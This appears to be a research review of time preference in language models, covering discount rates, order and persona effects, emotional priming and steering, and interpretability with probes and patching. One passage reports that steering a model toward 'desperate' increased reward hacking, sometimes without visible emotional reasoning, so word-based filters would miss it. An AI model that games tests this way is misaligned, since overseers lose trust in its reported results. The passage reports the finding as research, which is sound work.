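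The magnitude effect can be sensible. If collecting a later payment takes an hour of a user's time, an agent should be less willing to wait for an extra $10 than for an extra $1,000. If collecting it took no extra time, the agent would have less reason to treat the two offers differently.

In people, these effects are reliable but can be small. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a review of human experiments, found that changing how the rewards were described affected discounting in 25 of 26 experiments. In *Stuck in Time*, however, stating the zeros explained only 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the variation in people's discount rates. A model could therefore shift in the same direction as people but be far more sensitive to wording.

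The preprint found that the models discounted exponentially, which conflicts with the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4. The range of delays might explain some of the difference. At a k of 0.0016 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth $95.42 on the hyperbolic curve and $95.31 on an exponential curve with almost the same initial steepness. That 11-cent gap is too small to detect with any realistic number of answers. With a ten-year delay, the $100 is worth about $15 on the hyperbolic curve and about 30 cents on the exponential one. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two shapes only if the delays are long or the discounting is steep.

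The preprint proposes that the models' associations between words cause the framing effects. A language model represents each word or number as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words used in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers found that the embeddings of large sums of money were closer to those of words about delay and the future. On their account, reading "$3,000" moves a model toward the later option because large sums and distant dates are associated in ordinary writing.

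This would explain the magnitude effect without any calculation of value, but the evidence so far is a correlation. One test would be to offer 300,000 cents instead of $3,000, which changes the number but not the value. If large numerals cause the effect, the model should wait more often when the offer is in cents. Percentages allow another comparison with people. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* found that the magnitude effect weakened, for both losses and gains, when the wording emphasized the relative difference between the two sums.

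The preprint also argues that the models were not just repeating published findings, since they showed no decimal effect and discounted exponentially rather than hyperbolically. The missing decimal effect is weak evidence for this. The review of human experiments attributes the effect to three experiments by one group, so the models' training data probably contains far less text about it than about the magnitude effect. The exponential discounting is better evidence, because hyperbolic discounting is the best-known result in the field and a model that imitated the literature should reproduce it.

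### Order and labels

The effect of the order of the options depends on the rest of the prompt. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues set no deadline, Qwen3-4B kept the same preference between the six-month and ten-year sums whichever came first. With a deadline of one to five years, the order decided its answer, so across both orders it chose the ten-year sum 47 to 53 percent of the time, which looks like guessing. Changing the label format or raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

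By contrast, the order of the options greatly changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers when there was no deadline, but with a deadline the Claude models made the right choice at least 95 percent of the time. A model that passes an order check in one version of a task may therefore fail it in another, so researchers need to repeat the check whenever they change the context.

A fixed order can also produce choices that look like a known bias. In the sample prompts that Coda-Forno and colleagues give for *CogBench*, option 1 always has the earlier date. It reads "Receive 500 dollars now" in one set of questions and "Pay 500 dollars now" in another. A model that always picked option 1 would seem impatient about gains, because it would take the money at once, and patient about losses, because it would pay $500 now instead of $550 in a year. This would look like an extreme sign effect, even though the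 model's choices depended only on the order of the options.

Researchers usually correct for a model's preference for one answer position by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, as *Utility Engineering* does. Malberg and colleagues instead reversed the order in a random half of their tests. Both methods keep this preference from biasing the overall estimate, but they can also hide it.

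Suppose that a model always takes $1,000 now when the later sum is below $1,500, always waits when it is above $3,000, and picks whichever option is listed first when it is in between. Averaged over both orders, the model chooses to wait exactly 50 percent of the time across the whole middle range, so there is no single amount at which it is indifferent. A fitted curve would still put an indifference point near the middle, perhaps at $2,200, and would wrongly suggest that the model weighs the two options carefully at that amount. Reporting the results for each order separately would show the problem.

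### Learned patterns or unstable answers

These shifts may occur because models have learned human patterns of choice from text, or because their answers are so unstable that almost any change in the prompt can alter them. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen ask the related question of whether models' choices come from structured internal representations or from matching surface patterns. The models they tested reproduced familiar human biases, which by itself is consistent with either answer.

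The models' own explanations suggest that they learned these patterns from text, but such explanations are poor evidence. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose repeatedly between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that started at 20 cents and fell by one cent at a time. It switched to the later reward when the sooner one reached 16 cents. Its explanation described the choice as a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting, but also stated that the sooner money came "one week earlier", when it came three weeks earlier. The model had evidently learned how people write about these experiments, but that knowledge may not have produced its choice.

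The direction of the reversals is more informative. Suppose a model takes the sooner reward with probability p when it is immediate and q when both rewards are a month further away. If the answers are independent, the model makes the human-like reversal with probability p(1 − q) and the opposite one with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, which is the systematic effect of moving the dates. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, for example, the model makes the human-like reversal in 36 percent of pairs and the opposite one in 6 percent, a difference of 30 percentage points. If both are 0.5, each reversal occurs in 25 percent of pairs and the difference is zero.

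*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that, at the lowest reasoning settings, models chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one in 38.9 percent of cases. They made the opposite error in 9.5 percent. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3 percent. Counting both errors shows that noise was not the whole explanation, because the first remained more common even though more reasoning reduced both.

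By this standard, the preferences that Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B reversed look learned, since nearly all the reversals went in the human direction. Instability better explains Qwen3-4B's answers under a deadline, which changed with order but not with the size of the reward. It may also explain the irregular choices of most models in *Sparks of Rationality*. Either learning or instability could explain why GPT-4's discount rate differs between languages.

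*EconEvals* gives each model a reliability score, which measures whether its choices reflect a consistent tendency or noise. As with the Kirby consistency score, this score alone is not enough to settle the question, because a model that has memorized a textbook example is also consistent.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could repeat the test by Bini and colleagues with the two pairs in separate prompts, the order of the options swapped, and the familiar numbers replaced by, for example, $340 and $374, which keep the 10 percent premium. Reversals that come from memorized answers should disappear with the new numbers, while those that come from a general human-like pattern should remain after all three changes. If the reversals became equally common in both directions, or depended on the order, the cause would be instability.

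The hidden-zero effect allows an even sharper test because, in people, it depends on which option the zero is added to. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. Rewriting the first option as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks" makes that person prefer the £120, but adding "£0 today" to the second option has no effect. A model that had learned the human pattern should shift only when the zero is added to the £100 option, while a model that reacts to any extra words should shift in both cases.

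## How assigned roles and instructions change the choice

A prompt can describe the chooser without changing the options. This is usually done with a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer or act as a described person or role. A language model's output depends on all the text in its context, so "you are a finance minister" can influence its answer just as the amounts and dates do. A persona prompt may state a relevant fact, such as a shortage of money, or specify a preference to express or an emotion to feel. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) proposes this as a research method, in which economists give a model "endowments, information, preferences, and so on" and observe its choices in a simulation.

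A model that takes the sooner payment after being told to be present-oriented has followed an instruction. The prompt does not alter the model itself, so a new conversation without the instruction starts from the same default preference, meaning the pattern of the model's choices when the prompt assigns no role. These experiments therefore measure how well models follow a role.

Instructions sometimes give an agent good reason to change its choice. If a user writes that they would rather have less money now than more later, the agent has learned a relevant fact and should move toward the sooner payment. But if a company tells the same agent to act as a cheerful young assistant only to set its tone, any resulting change in how it handles savings is an unwarranted side effect. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses personas in a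 waiting task based on the Stanford marshmallow experiments. The paper also distinguishes role-play from personalization and warns that personas can bias behavior.

### An instruction to be future-oriented

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Ali Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models from six companies the switching list that offers a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that falls to 13 cents over eight questions. Each model replied only with the number of the first question where it chose the later payment. A switch at 19 cents gives a δ of 19/20, or 0.95, for the three-week gap.

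The prompt told the model to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others. The researchers defined manipulability as the average δ in the future-oriented runs minus the average δ in the present-oriented runs. They put its maximum at 0.33, the difference between δ values of 0.95 and 0.62.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, which both reason step by step before they answer, came close to that maximum. The related models DeepSeek-Chat and Grok 3 were well below it, so reasoning probably helped. GPT-4o's δ fell instead of rising when the prompt told it to be future-oriented.

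A low score can have different causes. Grok 3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave such scattered answers that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the two models to random number generators. GPT-4o's shift may therefore be noise. The answer format could also explain it, because a higher question number means a later switch and so less patience. A model that associated the future with higher numbers would look more impatient when told to think ahead. Reversing the list would test this.

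The list also can't register much of an increase in patience from a model that is already patient. Any hyperbolic chooser with a k below about 0.0026 per day switches at 19 cents, and all four models that took the Kirby questionnaire in the default role had a k below that. A model this patient would have a δ of 0.95 without any instruction, so its manipulability would reflect only how far the present-oriented instruction lowered δ.

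The small stakes and short gap between payments also limit the results. Waiting gains at most seven cents. Someone who saves diligently for retirement may reasonably not care whether 20 cents arrives in one week or four, so it is unclear what a future-oriented person should answer. Because neither payment was immediate, the test cannot detect present bias.

### Disaster, office and country

Mazyaki and colleagues also varied the model's role and circumstances. One prompt placed it in a national disaster, with scarce resources and an uncertain future. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 Mini moved toward the sooner payment, which the researchers interpret as imitation of human present bias under stress. But scarcity and uncertainty are good reasons to want money sooner, so the shift looks warranted. The prompt also told the model to forget it was an AI and answer as a human, which may account for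 part of the shift.

When told to act as finance ministers, the same two models favored the later payment. The prompt offered the 20 cents to the minister and did not mention public money, so the preference probably reflects what people expect of finance ministers. Both models also chose patiently when told to act as an AI agent or assistant. The researchers conclude that models which understand time orientation consider themselves future-oriented. But "AI assistant" is also a role, and the models may have learned to associate it with careful calculation.

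A model may be playing a role even when it isn't assigned one. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to explain why it switched at 14 cents, it replied that it had estimated a discount rate common in experiments and aimed for a believable human answer. In another run, it switched at 16 cents. If the model's explanation is accurate, its default answers are estimates of what a typical person would choose.

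None of the 12 models changed its answers when the prompt placed it in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues count this as a failure to personalize, but an agent can infer fairly little about a person's patience from their country. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, drawing on a global survey, found that economic preferences vary even more between individuals than between countries. Iranian inflation would not justify a shift either, since it does not reduce the value of a payment in cents.

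A role can also affect whether a model chooses correctly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues wrote eight versions of their investment prompt, some of which gave the decision to a household head, an individual or a committee. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month sum would arrive in time. Most models chose it more often when a committee was deciding and less often when the prompt presented the decision as a personal choice. Without a deadline, changing the version shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

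### Playing a heroin user in treatment

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested a persona that matches the heroin users in the study by Kirby and colleagues, so human data exist for it. They told Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to answer as a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years, had a high school education and was receiving counseling and medication as an outpatient. The default persona was again the 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The table shows k from the questionnaire, the median k from the search for switching points, and the number of items that had a switching point.

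| Chooser and method | Default persona or comparison group | Heroin user |
|---|---|---|
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 0.018 (26 items) | 0.033 (24 items) |
| Qwen3-8B, search | 0.057 (8 items) | 0.002 (9 items) |
| Qwen3-4B, search with reasoning | 0.037 (10 items) | 0.117 (3 items) |
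| Qwen3-8B, search with reasoning | 0.046 (12 items) | 0.012 (13 items) |

On the questionnaire, the persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both models, close to the human ratio of 1.9. This agreement is weaker than it looks because only three of the 27 items have break-even rates between 0.0016 and 0.0041. A consistent chooser could therefore produce either increase by changing at most three answers.

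In the search, the persona made Qwen3-4B less patient and Qwen3-8B more patient. The medians for Qwen3-8B are based on few items, but its answers when it reasoned first also suggest more patience. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items and explained that waiting "might help me stay focused on my recovery." It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, saying the delay might help with impulse control. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, took $20 today over $400 in a week.

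Qwen3-4B seems to have followed the stereotype of an addict who cannot wait, and Qwen3-8B that of an addict in treatment who practices self-control. The persona's mention of treatment gives some basis for the second stereotype, but Kirby's heroin users were also in treatment and were still less patient than the comparison group. The two personas also differ in employment and finances, so addiction may not be the only cause of Qwen3-4B's shift.

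### The simulated Global Preferences Survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a much larger experiment based on real people. The Global Preferences Survey had measured patience and five other preferences in about 80,000 people in 76 countries, and the researchers simulated about 70,000 of them. Each prompt was written in the language of the original interview and gave one respondent's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability. The model made five choices between money today and money in 12 months, and rated its willingness to give something up now for a later benefit. The researchers used seven models and ran GPT-4o mini a second time in English, which gave eight sets of answers.

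The models reproduced some differences between groups, but often got their size wrong. People's patience rises with age and then falls, and seven of the eight sets followed that pattern, but the fitted curves peak at about age 25 for people and between about 32 and 51 for the models. People who rate their mathematical ability highly are slightly more patient, and this link was six to ten times as strong in the models. Women in the survey were slightly less patient than men of the same age and ability, but only three of the eight sets showed this.

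The simulations reproduced differences between countries less accurately. In the human survey, a country's average patience correlates at 0.63 with the logarithm of its income per person. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.29. For GPT-4o mini, it was −0.03 in local languages and 0.25 in English, although the respondents' details were the same. The models often gave a country the wrong level of patience, but they did so consistently rather than at random. Country averages from two random halves of the respondents agreed almost perfectly.

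For individuals, the simulated and real answers were positively related in nearly every country, but only weakly. Someone whom a model rated one point more patient was on average 0.07 points more patient in the survey. Once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and cognitive ability, the relationship disappeared. The models' answers therefore added almost nothing to what a simple statistical formula could predict from the demographic facts in the description.

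### Describing one particular user

Even a detailed description of a person may not let a model predict that person's patience well. A digital twin is a model that is given detailed information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 new outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's real answers. If the correlation were the same for patience, and patience were roughly normally distributed, the twins would correctly identify the more patient of two random people about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

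Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report an accuracy of 74.8 percent with full descriptions, 74.6 percent with 14 demographic facts, and 73.4 percent with no description. Most of this accuracy comes from predicting what people in general would answer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins' answers drift toward the average and vary less than people's. An agent with this fault would serve very patient and very impatient users worst. Patience may be especially hard to predict, since Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that personas did worst on subjective questions and on those that people answer in many different ways.

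Kinzinger and Hartmann got more encouraging results with twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They tested the twins on 183 held-out questions. Accuracy rose with the amount of information about each person, and the best correlation was 0.59, enough to rank two people correctly about 70 percent of the time. With all the information included, every model was more accurate with the person's past answers than with a written summary of them. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini also did better with the full text of a person's answers (72 percent accuracy) than with a summary (68 percent).

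A description alone is therefore a poor way to make an agent as patient as a particular user. An instruction such as "be future-oriented" can move some models in the right direction, but it does not specify a δ, and a persona leaves the model to infer one from stereotypes. Showing the agent the user's past choices between sooner and later sums would probably work better, although researchers would need to test this on new choices about delayed money.

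## How emotional context changes the choice

Prompts often contain emotional text because people often ask for help when they are upset. Research on people offers a benchmark for how emotion might affect patience, but only the findings on sadness are reasonably clear.

### Emotion and patience in people

Lerner, Li and Weber (2013), in *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, offered people a choice between a payment now and a larger one in three months. To avoid the wait, the median sad participant accepted 13 to 34 percent less than the median neutral participant. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones, so bad feelings in general do not explain the result.

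In another experiment in the same paper, sadness increased present bias but did not make people more impatient overall. In the present-bias formula, sadness lowered β but did not change δ. If a person's β is normally 0.90, sadness would lower it to between 0.59 and 0.78. If this is right, sadness should have little effect when both payments are in the future.

*Does sadness bring myopia*, an experiment with college students, also found that sadness strengthened the preference for immediate money, especially when the rewards were larger. The evidence for other emotions is weaker. A 2011 experiment reported that a happy mood made people more patient, but FORRT's replication database lists a failed attempt to repeat it (*Happiness and Time Preference*). Mascioli (2023) could not reproduce an earlier finding that gratitude increases patience, possibly because too much time passed between the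 mood exercise and the choices. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled the experiments on short-term stress and found no effect. *The influence of anger on delay discounting* describes earlier results on positive and negative emotions as inconsistent. None of these failures concerns sadness, but they are a reason not to assume that every emotion has a known effect on people that a model could match.

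Emotions also tend to coincide with circumstances that affect the choice. Someone who has just lost their job is likely to be poorer and sadder, and either could make them want money sooner. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* (Blain, Globig and Sharot, 2025) separated the two during the market crash of 2020. The researchers tested 1,145 people in late March, as unemployment was rising, and 200 of them again in June, as the market recovered. People whose income had fallen discounted the future more steeply, and the link did not depend on how bad they felt. The researchers could not assign people to lose income, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, although following the same people over time makes this less likely.

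For an agent, this result suggests that a loss of income justifies a shift toward taking money sooner, while the accompanying mood is at best a noisy sign of that loss.

### How emotion reaches a model

A user may express an emotion while asking for something. In emotional priming, the prompt contains emotional text or tells the model to feel an emotion. Researchers can also use activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations without changing the prompt.

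Whether a shift in the model's choice is warranted depends on how the emotion is introduced. A user's fear may be a clue about their finances, while an instruction to feel sad works like a persona prompt. Steering gives the model no information about the user or the money, so any shift it causes is unwarranted.

Few of the recent experiments involve delayed payments. *Sparks of Rationality*, which used both priming and steering, included a choice between sooner and later payments. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put the emotion in the user's message. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had models imagine an emotional scene before playing a card game. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their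 function in a large language model* (2026) both used steering.

| Experiment | What the model does | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparks of Rationality*, discounting task | Chooses between sooner and later money | Patience |
| *Sparks of Rationality*, gambles | Chooses between a sure sum and a gamble | Risk-taking |
| Ho and colleagues | Draws from four decks and sees each result | Learning |
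| Zhao and colleagues | Answers questions with a known correct answer | Accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues | Cooperates, bargains or bids in games | Strategic behavior |
| Anthropic | Writes code that has to pass tests | Cheating |

### Sadness and delayed money

*Sparks of Rationality* tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers ran the Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning and tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Olmo. One set of offers gave a choice between money today and a larger sum after 7 to 180 days. Another used smaller sums, from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, with gaps of two to six weeks. The researchers prompted the models to weigh the payoff of waiting against the length of the wait. They chose sadness for this task because of the findings by Lerner and colleagues.

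They summarized each model's answers with a curve for the probability of choosing the later payment:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))

As before, d is the number of days between the payments and r is the premium. The model is indifferent between the two payments when b₀ + b₁d + b₂r = 0, which defines a line relating premium to delay. For a hyperbolic chooser offered money today, this line is r = kd. With k = 0.0016, the chooser needs a premium of about 1 percent to wait a week and 29 percent to wait 180 days.

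With reasoning and no emotional text, Qwen3-4B's line sloped the wrong way, meaning the model accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B came closest of all the models to the expected pattern, with and without reasoning. Sad text did not consistently make the other models' choices more orderly. In several, the share of choices for the later option still did not rise steadily with the premium per day of waiting.

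A shift in such a model is hard to interpret. Suppose sadness makes Qwen3-4B choose the later payment less often. If the change comes from offers with a one-week delay, the model might now reject a one-week delay while still accepting a six-month delay for a smaller premium. That would not make it less patient in any useful sense.

Extra randomness can also look like a change in patience. If a model waits on 80 percent of offers and emotional text turns half of its answers into coin flips, it will then wait on 65 percent and seem less patient. A model that started at 20 percent would rise to 35 percent and seem more patient, although the same randomness was added to both. This is a real possibility because priming and steering each made Qwen3-4B's choices slightly less consistent on separate tests of rationality, and stronger emotion reduced consistency further. To rule it out, researchers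 would need to show that the model still responds properly to delay and premium under induced sadness, and that only the premium it requires to wait has changed.

Qwen3-8B is the best candidate for such a test, although it had switching points on few of the Kirby items.

The data could also show whether sadness affects models as it affected people in the experiment on present bias. In half of the small-sum offers, the sooner payment was available today, and in the other half it was two or four weeks away. A human-like effect of sadness should appear mainly in the offers with money available today. The fitted curve uses only the gap between the two payment dates, so it treats both halves alike.

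The paper's sample transcripts use fear instead of sadness. In them, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Without emotional priming, it worked out that the $100 would earn about five cents in a day at a realistic interest rate, which makes waiting clearly better, but then answered "Indifferent". Under fear priming, it began its reasoning by noting that "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear". It decided that money today would feel safer and took the $100.

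When the researchers steered the model toward fear, it also took the $100, but for no clear reason. It wrote that it was shaking, lost track of whether to pick the better or the worse option, and repeated the instructions several times. The steering strength was the highest the researchers considered suitable for this model. The model took the $100 because of role-play in one run and confusion in the other, but a count of choices would record both as impatience.

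In a transcript with no dates, Qwen3-8B chose $30 over $20 when neutral but expressed no preference after a prompt told it to be angry. It reasoned that an angry person might not care about the money. Time preference cannot explain such a result, so researchers should include some offers without a delay to check that a model prompted to be emotional still chooses the larger sum.

### Fear, anger and gambles

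The results for risk are easier to interpret because Qwen3-4B's baseline choices were consistent. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower. With reasoning and no emotional context, it nearly always picked the option with the higher average payoff.

Fear priming almost eliminated gambling, however good the odds, and milder wording did not reliably weaken the effect. Anger priming made the model gamble more, even when the gamble paid less on average. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments with people, found that the effects differed by emotion and varied moderately between studies. Fear and anger moved the model in roughly the expected directions, but much more strongly than they move people.

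Steering produced gradual changes. The researchers described the value of a gain x as x^ρ, where a ρ below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less value. Stronger steering toward fear lowered ρ from about 0.95 to 0.8. If the model treats probabilities accurately, a 50 percent chance of $100 is worth $48 to it when ρ is 0.95 and $42 when ρ is 0.8. The model also came to weigh losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, so it would need a possible win of $15 to risk losing $10 on a coin flip. Very strong steering was less useful because the model stopped responding properly to the payoffs.

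The two methods can even shift choices in opposite directions. In a choice between a gamble with even odds and one with unknown odds, sadness priming made Qwen3-4B choose the even odds somewhat more often, while steering toward sadness made it choose them less often. Only the steering result matches the human finding that the researchers used as a benchmark. Any effect of "sadness" on patience might also depend on the method.

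Reasoning made the models more consistent and also more responsive to emotion. With reasoning, their choices closely followed the gamble's average payoff, which had often barely affected them otherwise. But a model primed with an emotion could also use that emotion as a premise, going from "I am afraid" to "I should avoid the gamble". Turning on reasoning may therefore not reliably protect an agent that reads emotional text.

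A model may also seem impatient because it doubts that the later payment will arrive. If it sees even a 5 percent chance that the $105 won't come, it should value that payment at $99.75 on average and take the $100 today. This kind of uncertainty appeared in Qwen3-8B's reasoning under fear. Telling the model that both payments are guaranteed, then checking whether the effect of fear shrinks, would help separate perceived risk from impatience.

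### Steering toward an emotion and steering at random

Lin and colleagues tested steering on 23 models, most with four billion parameters or fewer. The models played seven standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining game and a sealed-bid auction. The researchers set these games in stories drawn from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and everyday jobs. They measured how far each answer moved, as a share of the available range, and how much of the movement went in the direction human studies predict.

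The most important comparison is with steering in a random direction, which has no emotional meaning. With reasoning, emotion steering moved Qwen3-4B's answers by an average of 23.9 percent of the range, and random steering moved them by 24.5 percent. Random steering moved answers slightly further in all 23 models. In Qwen3-4B, the net movement in the human direction was 1.4 percent with emotion steering and 0.3 percent with random steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was 6.3 percent with emotion steering and 0.6 percent with random steering.

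Emotion had a specific effect in some models, but any disturbance of the same size would have caused most of the shift. A study of how steering affects patience therefore needs the same control, a random direction of equal size. If the random direction makes a model choose "today" as often as a sad one does, the result is not evidence of an effect specific to sadness.

It is also unclear how well the steering induced each emotion. In a separate check, the researchers steered one layer of a Qwen2.5 model at a time and asked the model to name its emotional state. At a strength within the range used for the games, anger became the most likely answer for 20 of the 88 layers tested, but sadness and fear never did. In the games, they steered a third of the layers at once, which may have worked better.

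As in *Sparks of Rationality*, reasoning did not protect the models from emotional influence. Emotion steering shifted answers more with reasoning than without it in 18 of the 23 models, and longer reasoning was associated with larger shifts. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias grows as the model writes. To reduce the effect, they used a simple classifier, based on the words in the model's reasoning, to flag answers that emotion had probably affected, and then had the model reconsider them. This reduced the average shift in Qwen3-4B only from 23.9 to 22.1 percent.

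Anthropic's experiments point to a limit of any such filter. According to the news site The Decoder, steering Anthropic's model toward "desperate" increased reward hacking, in which a model passes a test through a trick instead of solving the task, while steering it toward "calm" reduced reward hacking. In some cases, the model steered toward "desperate" cheated even though its reasoning was methodical and showed no sign of emotion, so a classifier that relies on emotional words would probably miss these cases.

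The finding is evidence that emotion-related activity can change how an agent works, but it does not show whether the agent discounts later rewards more steeply. The coding tasks did not offer a larger reward for waiting. A model that cuts corners takes a quick success and leaves the real work undone, which resembles impatience, but it might cheat because it cannot find an honest solution.

### Anger in a card game

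Ho and colleagues used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 and make money overall. Before playing, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, and the scene stayed in its context during the game. Four open models played, each in three agent designs: one saw a list of past results, one also reasoned before each draw, and one kept notes on its strategy.

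On average, emotion had no significant effect on how often the agents chose the good decks. But the researchers ran each setup 18 times, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences of about one standard deviation or more.

Anger did matter in some setups. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept notes and had a bad first 20 rounds, it corrected its choices less in the next 20 in the anger condition. In the simplest agent design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier but made gpt-oss-20b settle later. Chance is unlikely to explain the Qwen result (p = 0.0003), even though an occasional difference would be expected by chance across 12 combinations of model and design. Settling earlier or later did not consistently lead to better or worse choices afterward.

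The game resembles intertemporal choice because the bad decks offer a larger gain now and worse results over time, but each draw pays out immediately. A player may favor a bad deck because it has not yet learned about the penalties, so the results concern learning from feedback. They are still relevant to agents because an agent that commits too early may stay with a poor plan, however patient it is.

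### When the user is upset

Zhao and colleagues put a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", in front of questions from six standard tests and gave them to Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy usually changed very little. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 95.0 percent without the added sentence and between 94.6 and 95.4 percent when it expressed one of six emotions. Rewording the problems lowered its score much more, to between 88.4 and 93.5 percent.

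Strengthening the wording from "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made only a small difference on medical exam questions. Sentences written by people and by GPT-4o had similar effects. The results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped or hurt consistently.

These findings are reassuring about accuracy, but a user's mood may still change a model's patience. In one question, about someone saving for a vacation, the correct answer was to stop eating lunch out. A model can answer this question correctly and still recommend the sooner payment to a frightened user. Choices between sooner and later payments often have no single correct answer, so emotion may influence them more. The greater variation on social questions is consistent with this idea, though those questions do have correct answers.

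Researchers could apply the logic of the market-crash study by giving an agent the same offer, such as $55 today or $75 in 61 days, in four versions that vary whether the user is calm or upset and whether they have just lost their income. The agent should be more supportive of taking the $55 after an income loss, whether the user is calm or upset. Distress alone should make no difference when the prompt states that the user's finances are sound. If the prompt leaves their finances unclear, the agent should ask about them or check the account balance before treating the user's tone as evidence.

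## Where time preference sits inside a model and how it can be shifted

A model's answers do not show how it arrived at them. With an open model, researchers can record the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, then change some of them to see whether the answer changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model whose choices under a deadline depended on the order of the options. This model suits such work because it answers without first reasoning step by step, which makes it easier to match tokens between two prompts.

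In one version of the investment prompt, the head of a household has a deadline, or time horizon, of eight months and chooses between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years.

### Layers and activations

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, and updates every list in each of 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list at "10 years" can include information about the $500,000 that precedes it. A feed-forward step then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, including the labels of the two options. The gap between those two labels' scores measures how strongly the model favors one option over the other.

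### What a linear probe detects

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the input "long-term" if the total is above a threshold. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 300 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer that avoided words about time. For example, an organization could focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting" or on "culture-building and capability development".

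Probe accuracy rose from about 80 percent at layer 0 to 99.2 percent at layer 26, which is one error in 120 test examples. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50 percent. The layer-26 probe also scored above 95 percent on answers that did mention times.

However, the researchers supplied both answers themselves and recorded the activations at the last token of each. The probe therefore detected which answer the model had just processed, not which one it would choose. In the household example, a probe like this could distinguish "$20,000 in 6 months" from "$500,000 in 10 years" without indicating which one the model would choose.

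### What activation patching adds

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the choice. Researchers run the household prompt with the eight-month horizon and save the activations. They then run a version without the horizon, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If y is the score gap between the two options, the effect is

recovery = (y_patched − y_without)/(y_with − y_without)

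Suppose the gap is 2 with the horizon and −6 without it. If patching one layer moves it from −6 to −2, recovery is 4/8, or 0.5. In one such pair of prompts, patching layer 18 gave a recovery of about 0.05, while patching layer 19 gave about 0.5. The researchers also patched in the other direction to measure how much of the gap this removed. Across 71 pairs, patching attention in layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component, removing about 56 percent of the gap.

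Patching every component is slow, so the researchers also used gradients to estimate the effects of many small changes at once. The table shows where the signal was strongest with each method.

| Method | Prompts | Attention | Feed-forward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Short-term and long-term answers | Layer 26 (both parts combined) | |
| Gradients | Choices between such answers | Layers 22 and 24 | Layers 34 and 35 |
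| Gradients | Investment offers | Layers 20 to 24 | Layer 31 |
| Patching | Investment offers | Layers 21 and 24 | Layers 31 and 35 |
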